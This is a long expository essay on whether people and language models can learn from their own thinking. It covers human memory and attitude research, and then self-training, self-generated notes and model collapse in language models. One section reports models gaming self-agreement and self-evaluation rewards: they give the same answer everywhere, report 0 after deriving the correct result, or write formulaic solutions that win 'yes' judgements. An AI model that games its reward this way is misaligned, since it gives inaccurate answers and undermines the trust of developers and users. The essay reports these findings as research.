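Much of the evidence that explaining helps people comes from tests taken soon afterwards. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* found much less evidence that the benefit lasts, and there is also much less evidence that it appears reliably in ordinary classrooms. The gains may well last in some cases, but teachers can't count on it. In the experiment with fictional facts, explaining had no advantage over re-reading after two weeks.

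### Practice at recalling

People can make a memory last longer without studying any new material. One way is retrieval practice, which means trying to recall something without looking at it. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students study a short passage on a scientific topic. Some studied it in four sessions. Others spent some of the four sessions writing down everything they could remember, without feedback. The table shows how much of the passage each group could recall later.

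| Group | After five minutes | After one week |
|---|---|---|
| Studied four times | 83% | 40% |
| Studied three times, recalled once | 78% | 56% |
| Studied once, recalled three times | 71% | 61% |

Students who only re-read the passage did best on a test after five minutes but worst after a week. By then their scores had fallen by 43 percentage points, compared with ten for students who had recalled the passage three times. A researcher who tested only after five minutes would have concluded that re-reading works best.

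The students received no new information while recalling, and those who recalled most had seen the passage least. The benefit therefore came from using what was already in their memory. Recalling taught them nothing about the topic beyond what was in the passage, but it helped them remember more of it. One likely reason is that they had practiced exactly what the later test required, whereas re-reading did not require them to recall anything.

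### Joining memories during rest

Memories can also change while a person is resting. In both waking and sleeping rodents, the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, repeats activity patterns from routes the animal has taken. Neuroscientists call this replay. It may strengthen individual memories, but it would be closer to learning by thinking if it could also join memories formed at different times.

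Momennejad, Otto and colleagues looked for this in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*. They had 24 people play a thief searching buildings for money. Each building had a main room, from which a player could go left or right into a side room with two cash registers. Suppose a player learned that the most money was on the left. Next, the player started directly in one of the side rooms. The amounts had changed, and the most money was now on the right. Finally, the player returned to the main room and chose a direction four times, without finding out what each choice would have earned.

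To choose correctly, players had to combine the layout they had learned earlier with the new amounts. The corridor task required something similar of Dyna, which had to pass information about the goal back to the starting point. Each player also completed control games in which the average amounts stayed the same. Players tended to switch direction only when the amounts had changed.

While learning the new amounts, players had three 30-second rests in a brain scanner. A face marked the main room and photographs of scenes marked the side rooms, or the other way round, so the researchers could look for brain activity typical of the main room's category, even though players had not seen that room since the first stage. Players who showed more of this activity while resting were more likely to switch later (a rank correlation of 0.54). The control games showed no such relationship (−0.13). Activity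 typical of the side rooms did not reliably predict switching.

The activity was strongest in the first rest, when the new amounts were most surprising, and had declined by the third. This fits a version of Dyna called prioritized sweeping, in which the agent rehearses the situations that could have led to a surprise.

These are correlations in a small group, and people who plan well may simply think about the main room more. The scans also can't show whether a player was replaying a route or deliberately working out what to do next. That distinction matters little for learning by thinking, because in either case the players got no new information about the main room while they rested. But the final choice came in the same session, so the experiment is evidence that people join memories during rest, but not that the result lasts. The experiment also didn't involve sleep.

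### What a model can use only in context

Language models have similar difficulty combining or rearranging what they have learned. After training on the name of Jennifer Lawrence's mother, Llama-2-7B could seldom name the mother's child. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. Models can usually answer such a question if the original sentence is in their context.

The curse follows from the way models learn to predict text from left to right. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B after A, but the reversed question requires predicting A after B. Probability theory connects the two:

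*p*(A | B) = *p*(B | A) · *p*(A) / *p*(B).

But the training doesn't require the model's predictions to follow this rule. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained on facts in only one direction scores the correct answer to a reversed question no higher than the wrong ones.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared giving a model information in its context with training it on that information. They used descriptions of invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington, the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some celebrities, the training text always put the name before the description. The test gave the description and four possible names. Without the training text, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash performed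 near chance. With the whole training set in its context, it was right almost every time. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same text, it was almost never right, because it chose names that had come after a description in training, and the correct names had only come before one.

The researchers then had a language model read the training text, write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and add them to the training set. After fine-tuning on this larger set, Gemini did about as well as it had with everything in context. The original text already implied the additions, so this is a clear example of thinking that makes stored information usable. Lampinen and colleagues also describe it this way, citing Lombrozo. However, they identify the model that wrote the additions only as "an LM", so Gemini may not have been learning from its own text.

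The same approach helped with simple logic. If all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. A model trained on many such pairs of statements drew the conclusion more reliably if its training text included worked-out inferences. The approach helped much less when the only fact the model had learned about a category was which larger category it belonged to, and the model had to infer everything else from that.

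How the researchers divided up the new text also mattered. If a document states a fact and then rephrases it, the model can predict the second sentence from the first, so it may learn little from the repetition. Training on each sentence separately avoided this and made the added inferences more useful.

### The reversal curse today

Larger models show a milder form of the problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first concert at the Boardwalk club. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could supply the missing part when given the text leading up to it. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. But when they answered without reasoning first, they couldn't reliably recall between a quarter and a third of them across questions with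 different wordings and directions.

For facts it had stored, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% of reversed ones. On multiple-choice questions, the reversed ones were no harder. The model could therefore recognize the link in both directions but produced the answer less reliably in reverse. Reasoning before answering reduced the gap from nine points to two.

Each of these questions was about a single fact, so there was little to deduce. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model find what it has stored, much as a person might search for a name on the tip of their tongue. In models that had learned to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not stored. But the model has to reason again for every question.

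Training can reduce the reversal curse, but the model may still store a fact separately for each direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods in which a model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. These methods worked only if the model had to predict the item that the reversed question would ask for, and the model seemed to store the two directions separately. If the same is true of models that train on written-out inferences, the training would mostly help with the inferences that were written out.

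### Models that take notes

Students preparing for a closed-book exam usually do more than read the textbook. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced SEAL, a method that has a model do something similar. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, short encyclopedia passages and had it list the implications of each. They then trained it on the text and these notes, and asked it questions without the text in its context. The table shows its accuracy after training on a single passage and after training on 200 together.

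| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone made almost no difference. The model's own notes helped, although everything in them came from the passage and what the model already knew. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, wrote better notes for a single passage, but this advantage disappeared with 200 passages.

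SEAL also trains the model to take better notes. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five sets of notes, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each set. They tested every copy with questions about the passage, then trained the model to write notes like those that raised the copies' scores most. After two rounds, its notes were slightly more useful than GPT-4.1's.

Reading a passage is an observation, so none of this is entirely learning by thinking. The gain from adding the model's notes to the passage is closer to it if the notes are the model's own work, as they were before SEAL training. After that training, the model still wrote notes on new passages without seeing any answers, but it had learned to write them from questions with an answer key. The notes also add training text, which might help regardless of what they contain.

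### Choosing how to study

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, by Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), deals with that difficulty by giving competing methods about the same amount of text. The researchers had a model propose its own strategies for studying a document, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a new fact to known ones or testing itself. The model then applied each strategy to the document, and the researchers used the results as training text.

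The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and 3,449 obscure questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. Every version of the model trained for the same number of steps. The training text was between 3.5 and 4 billion words long for every method except repetition.

| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| The original articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Questions and answers about the articles | 47.9% |
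| Active Reading, general strategies | 63.3% |
| Active Reading, strategies for a trivia contest | 66.3% |

The last version did about as well as the untrained model given the right article (65.9%). It had a hint about the kind of test to expect, but the general version did nearly as well without one. Lin and colleagues think variety gave Active Reading its advantage, because its text repeated itself less. Including more of the answers doesn't explain the advantage, since the question-and-answer text contained slightly more of them.

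Having the source text in context still helped much more on harder questions. On questions about companies' financial reports, some requiring calculation or further reasoning, the model trained with Active Reading scored 26.8%, while the untrained model scored 44.4% with the relevant report in its context. A model that has memorized the figures may still be worse at reasoning from them than one that has them in its context.

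The researchers also varied which model wrote the text. The small model scored 66.3% after training on text from a model of its own size and 62.3% after training on text from one with 70 billion weights. The large model also learned more from text by a model of its own size. In this experiment, then, the benefit did not depend on a stronger model writing the text. Lin and colleagues suggest that models learn best from material close to their existing knowledge.

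*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, a method that uses a stronger model as the teacher. The teacher lists the people, places and ideas in a small collection of documents, then writes about how they relate to one another. In *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang (2026) describes how GPT-4 turned one such collection into 455 million tokens of text. A Llama model with eight billion weights improved about 80% as much from training on this text as it did from being able to consult the documents.

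This shows that rewriting a small collection can make it much easier to learn, but not that a model can do the rewriting for itself. GPT-4 may have added knowledge that Llama lacked, or explained the material better than Llama could. Yang removes this help in a later part of the work, where a model learns from a fixed amount of human writing and then generates text that improves its own pretraining.

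### Learning from a copy that has the notes

SEAL and Active Reading train a model to reproduce its notes. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of imitation with two alternatives in *On-Policy Self-Training*. They gave Google's small Gemma 4 models only the names of topics, such as abstract algebra, with no documents, questions or answers. A model wrote its own questions, each with an answer and a rationale. It kept a question only if it reached the same answer again without seeing its earlier work, and again after rewording the question. It then discarded questions it already answered the same way every time, since it had little left to learn from them.

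The researchers used the resulting material in three ways. In the first comparison, the model simply learned to imitate the generated answers. In another, it answered the questions afresh and got a reward whenever it agreed with them. On-Policy Self-Training instead uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student sees only the question *x* and begins to answer. The teacher also sees the notes *z*, meaning the generated answer and rationale. At each token *t* of the student's answer, the two copies give these probabilities for what should come next:

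student: *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

teacher: *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *z*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁).

Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student learns to do without the notes what the teacher can do with them, which transfers an ability from the context to the weights. A model that trains on everything it writes should not change on average, but here the notes make the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so they change slowly and one bad batch of questions has little effect on them. The researchers tested this averaged copy.

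The table gives the average change in score for the smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B. The tests covered academic subjects, graduate-level science and everyday situations. When the model could reason first, they also covered school mathematics.

| Use of the generated answers | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating them | +1.7 points | +1.9 points |
| Rewarding agreement with them | +1.0 points | +1.7 points |
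| Showing them to the teacher | +7.3 points | +4.6 points |

The largest gain was on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, where the model's score when answering directly rose from 37.5% to 47.7%. When it could reason first, the model already scored 69.9% before this training, and 71.1% after. The model thus learned to answer directly some questions that it could already answer by reasoning, much as PaLM did after training on its most common answers.

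A further test suggests that the content of the notes mattered. The trained model scored 40.6% on MMLU with no notes and 40.2% with notes from a different question on the same topic. Notes with only the answer raised the score to 44.6%, notes with only the rationale to 45.8%, and notes with both to 47.7%.

False answers also did less harm as notes than as examples to imitate. The researchers turned off the filters and replaced three quarters of the answers with false ones. The model that imitated them fell to 33.1%, worse than with no training, while the model whose teacher had only seen them still reached 40.8%. A teacher can compare a false answer with its other knowledge. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that the model's consistent mistakes still get through their filters, and that the method can only amplify knowledge the model already has.

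This is close to a pure case of learning by thinking, although the researchers chose topics to match the tests. They also trained the model on mixtures of topics and gave it four tests that matched none of them, including MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

| Topics the model wrote about | MATH-500 | Average of the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.5% | 43.6% |
| Academic subjects and everyday situations | 48.0% | 43.8% |
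| Everyday situations and school mathematics | 55.8% | 45.5% |
| Academic subjects and school mathematics | 64.1% | 47.5% |
| All three | 51.6% | 44.4% |

The average score never fell, so the training did not generally damage abilities it did not cover. But the averages include a loss of 8.5 points on MATH-500 in one case and a gain of 7.6 in another. Including school mathematics among the topics did not reliably prevent losses, since the model's score on competition problems also fell when it trained on all three topics.

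### What a model loses

People forget over time, but a model's weights stay the same until it is trained again. For a model, the equivalent of a delayed test is therefore a test after further training on something else. Zweiger and colleagues ran one by training their model on its notes about several passages in turn and retesting it on the earlier ones. Its scores on those passages declined gradually but did not collapse. SEAL rewards notes for teaching the current passage and does not penalize them for what the model forgets.

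The loss can also affect abilities unrelated to the new material. Lin and colleagues used Active Reading to generate a trillion tokens from all of Wikipedia, then trained a Llama model with eight billion weights on them. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, higher than that of a Llama model with 405 billion weights. But its score on grade-school mathematics fell from 54.4% to 48.6%, and its score on basic programming fell from 48.0% to 39.4%. A developer who tested only its knowledge of facts would have missed these losses.

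These losses occurred even though half of the training text was ordinary pre-training text. Mixing in old material is a common precaution, and Yang mixed in 10% for the same reason. As in replay, the model revisits earlier material while learning something new. In Lin and colleagues' smaller experiments, the old material was hardly necessary, and leaving it out improved the model's recall of new facts by a couple of points.

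At a larger scale, though, old material also helped the model answer questions about the new facts. When the researchers added articles on other subjects, the model became worse at the original questions. For example, when asked who had won a certain award in 2010, one version named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in a different year. Raising the learning rate and adding much more ordinary text restored the model's accuracy without extra training on the articles that contained the answers. Lin and colleagues don't know whether the ordinary text restored a damaged ability or made the model better at absorbing new facts.

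Instead of changing the weights, a developer can save a model's conclusions in a file and put the relevant ones into its context later. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to such external memory as faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the weights as slower but more stable. A false conclusion in a file is easy to delete, and adding a new conclusion doesn't make the model worse at mathematics. But the system has to find the right note when a question comes up, and it can fail to do so, just as people who had memorized the story about the fortress often failed to use it.

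## What happens when the process is repeated without outside input

Once a model has stored its own conclusions, it can reason from them to further ones. If each round made it a little better, it could keep improving for as long as the process was repeated. But each round also starts from the mistakes of the one before. PaLM improved after training on its most common answers, but that was a single round. People also build on their earlier thoughts, and some experiments have found that this leads them away from the evidence they started with.

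### Attitudes that grow more extreme

In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser found that just thinking about something can make a person's attitude toward it more extreme. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) gave 64 students four- or eight-adjective descriptions of invented people and asked them to rate how much they liked each person, from −7 to +7. For each student, the researchers picked four people the student had rated moderately, at 3 or 4 in either direction. After rereading each of these descriptions, half of the students thought about the person for 90 seconds while the other half answered unrelated multiple-choice questions, and then all of them rated the person again.

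Among students who had spent the time thinking, 52% of attitudes became more extreme, compared with 39% in the control group, who had been busy with the questions. The thinkers liked the likeable people more and the dislikeable people less, though they had learned nothing further about anyone. The two groups differed only when the descriptions had four adjectives rather than eight. With four, the thinkers' ratings moved about half a point toward the extreme on average, while the others' moved a third of a point back toward neutral.

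Tesser and Cowan's explanation is that people fill in what a description leaves out. Someone who reads that a person is warm and honest may infer that they are also generous, and then like them more for it. A short description leaves more room for this. The inference may be reasonable, but the generosity is not separate evidence, so treating it as a further reason to like the person counts the same evidence twice. But the direct evidence for this explanation is weak. When the students wrote down their thoughts about each person, the thinkers did not list more thoughts that agreed with their attitude than the others did. Tesser and Cowan suspected that the others had caught up while writing, because the task had no time limit.

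The finding has held up reasonably well, with reservations. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, refer to repeated demonstrations of it. But Lassiter and Apple (1998), in *Need for cognition and thought-induced attitude polarization*, describe conflicting results about who is susceptible. People who enjoy thinking became more extreme than others in one set of studies and less extreme in another. *Cognitive complexity and the affects of thought on attitude change* reports results that conflict with Tesser's explanation and suggest that the effect is neither very general nor very powerful. Most of this research dates from before psychologists commonly registered their predictions in advance, so the effect's average size is hard to judge.

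According to *Rating our certainty*, asking people how confident they are may push them further toward their first opinion on subjective questions, especially without feedback, but can make them more cautious about questions with a right answer.

### Remembering what one only imagined

Thinking can also change what people believe about their own past. *Imagination inflation* (Garry, Manning and Loftus, 1996) found that people who imagine a childhood event become more confident that it happened. Adults first rate how likely it is that each of 40 events happened to them as children, on a scale from 1 to 8. Two weeks later, they imagine four of eight events that people usually rate as unlikely. The researchers then pretend to have lost the first questionnaire and ask everyone to fill it in again. Confidence tends to rise more for the four events that people imagined than for the other four.

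Critics attributed the effect to regression to the mean. If someone gives an event an unusually low rating partly by chance, their next rating will probably be higher whether or not they imagine the event. But this should also happen with unlikely events that people did not imagine, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of imagining from regression. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (Dudek and Polczyk, 2025) cites several experiments that replicated the effect. In its study of 279 people, those who distrusted their memories were no more susceptible than the others.

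Another objection is that imagining an event might bring back a true memory of it. Nichols and Loftus (2019), in *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?*, avoided this problem by using actions from a laboratory session. Participants heard short instructions, such as to push a toy car. They carried out some, imagined carrying out others and only listened to the rest. A week later they imagined various actions, including some that were not in the first session. After another week, 244 participants tried to remember what they had done in the first session.

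Participants claimed to have performed 3% of the actions that they had neither heard nor imagined. The rate rose to 9% for new actions they had imagined once and 16% for those they had imagined five times. Some people remembered stacking checkers or faking a sneeze when they had only imagined doing it. The researchers chose which actions people imagined, but their choice gave no evidence that the actions had taken place.

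Imagining an event affects childhood memories less than popular accounts suggest. Brewin and Andrews (2016) reviewed the research in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* and concluded that imagining an event raises people's belief in it only slightly, and they still think it probably did not happen. Studies in which many people came to remember a false event used stronger methods, such as false testimony from relatives.

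One explanation is that people remember what they imagined but forget where it came from. Dudek and Polczyk describe an earlier experiment that tried to help people keep track of the source. Some people imagined the events through their own eyes, which made the images less like old memories. Some judged beforehand how plausible such events were in general, which gave them another explanation for why the events felt familiar. Only people who did both resisted the effect. A language model that trains on its own text has a similar problem, because ordinary training doesn't distinguish statements the model generated from statements written by a person who had checked them.

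### Iterated learning

These experiments involve only a few rounds of thinking. In 2007 the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish worked out what should happen over many rounds of iterated learning, in which the first learner studies some examples, forms a hypothesis and uses it to produce new examples. The second learner studies only those examples and produces more for the third, and so on.

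Griffiths and Kalish assumed that each learner starts with the same prior, *p*(*h*), which is the probability that they give to each hypothesis *h* before seeing any examples. After seeing data *d*, the learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

*p*(*h* | *d*) = *p*(*d* | *h*) · *p*(*h*) / *p*(*d*).

The learner then adopts a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities. Suppose that at some point in the chain the chance that a learner holds each hypothesis matches the prior. The examples that such a learner produces then have the probabilities *p*(*d*), so the chance that the next learner adopts hypothesis *h* is

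Σ *p*(*h* | *d*) · *p*(*d*) = Σ *p*(*d* | *h*) · *p*(*h*) = *p*(*h*),

where the sums run over all possible data. This is the prior again, so a chain that has reached the prior stays there. Under mild conditions, for instance that every hypothesis could produce any of the examples, the chain gets there from any starting point.

For example, learners might believe that a relationship between two quantities is either rising or falling, with an 80% chance that it is rising. Each learner sees one example, which points to the previous learner's hypothesis 90% of the time. The true relationship is falling.

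| Learner in the chain | Chance of believing in a rising relationship |
|---|---|
| First | 37% |
| Second | 57% |
| Third | 68% |
| Fifth | 77% |
| Tenth | 80% |

The first learner is probably right. By the tenth, the original example has almost no influence, even though no learner has made a mistake in reasoning. The tenth learner is about as likely to believe in a rising relationship as someone who had seen no examples.

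This result depends on how learners choose a hypothesis and which data they see. If each learner instead chose whichever hypothesis seemed most probable, the chain could exaggerate the prior. In this example, with a 95% prior for the rising relationship, every learner would choose it whatever data they saw. If every learner could also consult the original data, the influence of those data would not fade along the chain.

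Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the idea with people who learned how the length of one bar depended on the length of another. The first learner in each chain studied pairs of bars, then predicted one length from the other. Each later learner studied the previous learner's predictions as if they were the correct answers. The original pairs followed a rising line in some chains, and in others they followed a falling line or a U-shaped curve, or were random. Within nine learners, most of the chains had arrived at a rising line, whatever pattern they started with. The theory predicted this result, because earlier research had found that people learn rising lines most easily.

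The mathematics would be the same for a single learner who forgot the evidence after each round and relearned from their own output. They would end up believing whatever they were inclined to believe before seeing any evidence. This could still be an improvement if the original data were misleading and the learner's expectations were good.

### Model collapse

In machine learning, the corresponding problem is model collapse, in which models lose variety and accuracy as each one trains on the output of the last. For a simple example without language, suppose we draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and estimate its mean and variance from them. We then draw 100 new numbers from the estimated curve, discard the old ones, and repeat.

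The standard method, maximum likelihood, estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. This is slightly too small, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. With 100 numbers, the expected variance falls by 1% each round:

E[σ²ₖ₊₁] = (1 − 1/100) · σ²ₖ.

After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 would correct the bias, but a typical run would still lose more than half of its variance. The average across runs would stay at its original level because a few runs would happen to grow wider. The distribution's mean also drifts randomly, with nothing to return it to its starting value.

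This can happen to a language model that trains on everything it writes, even though the average update to its weights is zero. The model trains on a particular sample, which always differs a little from the average, and the next round starts from the result. Rare items are especially likely to be lost. If a model tells a certain joke 2% of the time, there is a 13% chance that the joke will be missing from a sample of 100. A new model that copied the frequencies in that sample would never tell the joke.

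In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse in language models. They trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacement text, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. The later models predicted real text less well and produced stranger output. Given the start of a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth model went on to list jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

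### Keeping the original data

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, also in 2024, argued that collapse results from throwing the old data away. In practice, text written by models joins the human text on the internet and does not replace it. We can see why this matters by returning to the normal distribution and keeping every number. In the second round, the pool has 200 numbers, half of them original. The new numbers make up a smaller share of the pool each time, so they move the estimate less. In round *k* the expected variance falls by only

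1 / (100*k*²),

which is 1% in the first round, 0.25% in the second and 0.01% in the tenth. These losses add up to less than 2%, however long the process continues.

| Rounds | Variance left if new data replace the old | Variance left if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data. The error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each round's data replace the earlier data, but it never exceeds about 1.64 times the error after the first round if the data accumulate. They found the same contrast in experiments with small language models and with models that generate images and molecules.

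Keeping the original data therefore prevents most of the damage, though the pool takes more compute to train on as it grows. But the variance in the table never rises above its starting value, because these procedures train on whatever the model produces. For a model to improve, something has to select the better outputs, and the result depends heavily on what selects them.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

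Several teams have tested what happens when they repeatedly train a model to favor its own most common answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a mathematics model with seven billion weights write 32 solutions to each problem. They rewarded every solution that ended in the most common answer, updated the weights and moved on to new problems. At its best, the model scored about twice as high on three competition tests as it had before training. On two of the three training sets, it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers.

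On the third set, which had about 17,000 harder problems, the model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply while its reward jumped. The researchers found that it was writing nearly random text, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. If a model always gives the same answer, its answers always match, so it earns the highest possible reward. A model that trained on the correct answers kept improving.

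*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained in this way on science questions. Asked how much sugar would produce a solution of a certain strength, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the maximum speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. The model could still solve these problems, but training had taught it not to report the solutions. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports the same behavior, also with 0 as the answer, in a model whose accuracy rose briefly before falling to nearly zero.

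He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared five rewards that a model can calculate from its own outputs, including agreement and various measures of confidence. All five raised accuracy at first and lowered it later, but they failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer led to very short answers, because each additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding two other measures of confidence led to repetition, because a model gives the next word a very high probability when it repeats itself. Even with the most stable settings the researchers found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

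He and colleagues also explain mathematically why agreement can't correct a common mistake. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to its most common answer to a question, then a full round of training changes it to *p*′, where

*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = *c* · *p* / (1 − *p*).

The constant *c* is greater than one and depends on how tightly training ties the model to its previous version. If *c* is 2, an answer with a probability of 40% rises to 57% after one round and 99.9% after ten. Actual training steps are smaller but go in the same direction. As long as the same answer remains the most probable, the model ends up giving it every time, whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had reached the same conclusion. The outcome is more extreme than in iterated learning, where a chain that starts with an 80% preference settles at 80%.

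To see this happen, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. In 22 cases the model only became surer of the answer it already favored. It changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. But training on problems where the model mostly reinforced wrong answers still led it to solve two other problems it had got wrong before, so becoming more decisive can help on one question while doing harm on another. The researchers also found that training on a small set of problems did not cause collapse, so a developer could still use the method for a limited purpose.

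The formula treats each question separately, so it does not explain why a model would answer 0 to all of them. This probably happens because the questions share the same weights, which lets the model find one answer that earns a reward everywhere. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model trained on 64 multiple-choice questions mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. The paper also calculates how large an added reward for variety would need to be to prevent collapse. At 80% of that level every run collapsed, and at about 120% none did. Such a reward keeps other answers available but does not identify the right one.

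Asking a model to judge its own answers can fail in the same way as counting votes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward depended on its own answers to questions about its solutions. The model improved a great deal, but with much longer training its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. It had learned to write formulaic solutions that led it to answer "yes" to those questions even when the solutions were wrong. Supplying the correct answers for 10% of the problems, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. This supports Han and colleagues' view that such a loop is reliable only when connected to something outside the model.

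Developers can also delay the problem without any correct answers. One version of Co-rewarding, in which the model is rewarded for matching answers from a slowly changing copy of itself, improved steadily throughout the experiment. Another version remained stable on one set of problems but collapsed on a second. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when performance peaks, but finding the peak requires a few problems with known answers. Most of these experiments used small models, and larger ones may last longer before collapsing. In a study by He and colleagues, the timing of the collapse depended mainly on how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy before training.

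### Ten reflections on the same chapter

A model may also lose variety when it has no reward to exploit. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy what would correspond to daydreaming or reflection in a language model. Karpathy answered that people use a book as a prompt for their own thoughts rather than simply absorbing it, and then reconcile those thoughts with what they already know. He would like models to do the same during pre-training.

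The obstacle, in his view, is that a model's reflections lack variety, even though each one looks fine on its own. If someone asks a model to think about a chapter ten times, they will get reasonable thoughts, but much the same ones each time. He gave the example of ChatGPT, which he said told only about three jokes. A model that kept training on such reflections would get worse.

Karpathy thought that developers could probably make a model's output more varied, but that the model might then drift into rare words or a language of its own. He had not run experiments to test this. He also suggested that AI companies have had little reason to try, because most of the tasks they care about don't require variety.

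Lin and colleagues' results partly support this argument. When their models wrote training text about Wikipedia articles, paraphrases taught much less than text written with many different study strategies. They got more variety by changing the model's task, so asking the same question ten times may underestimate how many different thoughts a model can produce. But their models wrote only once, and about human documents. Karpathy's warning concerns a model that keeps learning from its own reflections, and the experiments on model collapse are better evidence about that case.

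Karpathy added that people collapse too. He said children say surprising things because they have not yet settled into the usual ways of thinking, while adults return to the same thoughts and learn more slowly. He recommended seeking out variety, such as by talking to other people. This was a conversational remark, not a research finding. Tesser's experiments partly support it, since people moved further in a direction they had already taken, but they thought for only 90 seconds, so the results can't show what happens over a lifetime.

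### Dreams as a source of variety

Patel then brought up the idea that dreams might protect people from this kind of collapse. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposed such a hypothesis in 2021, based on overfitting, which happens when a neural network learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Engineers often reduce overfitting by distorting the examples or randomly switching off parts of the network during training. Hoel suggests that daily life is repetitive enough for the brain to overfit too, and that dreams help because they are sparse, strange and unlike the day's events.

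If he is right, people can benefit from experiences they generate themselves, even false ones. A dream about a flying staircase would teach a person nothing about staircases, but it might stop their brain from relying too heavily on details of the few they use every day. This would help people apply what they already know, rather than give them new knowledge.

Hoel's hypothesis remains unproven. One observation in its favor is that people who spend a long time on a repetitive new task, such as playing Tetris, often dream about it. But this would also happen if dreams were a by-product of the brain strengthening recent memories. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to check whether dreams help people with unfamiliar situations more than they help them remember familiar ones. They would also have to separate the effect of dreaming from the other effects of sleep, which is difficult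 because they can't easily prevent dreams without disturbing sleep.

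## Where people and models differ

Some of the models trained to reward their own answers collapsed after about 1,000 steps. People think every day for decades without a comparable collapse, so they may have something that the models' training lacked. The argument from people to models relies on the unstated premise that a model training on its own outputs has everything the human cases depend on. There are several reasons to doubt this premise, although each has a reply.

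### Who chooses the question

In most of the experiments on people, a researcher decided what they would think about. Participants in the cup experiment, for example, didn't have to come up with the idea of imagining the cups tilting. This help can matter a great deal. The adults with contradictory beliefs about motion did not revise them without a prompt.

Suppose that someone has 1,000 beliefs, and exactly two of them contradict each other. The number of pairs to check is

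1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500.

A researcher who points out the right pair of beliefs gives the person log₂ 499,500, or about 19 bits, of information about where to look, but none about which belief is false. The person still has to work that out by thinking. Without the researcher, they might never compare the two.

People sometimes find good questions alone. Darwin came up with his own analogy, and the good physics students chose which lines to explain. But this evidence is historical or correlational. The controlled experiments mainly show what people can gain from a well-chosen question, and are weaker evidence about what they would gain on their own.

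But a model can have the same help, because developers can give it millions of questions without answers, and it can also write its own. In Self-Instruct, a 2023 method that Han and colleagues mention, a model expanded 175 tasks written by people into about 52,000. Training on these tasks raised the model's score on an instruction-following test by 33 percentage points. The Gemma models needed even less human input, since they wrote their questions from topic names.

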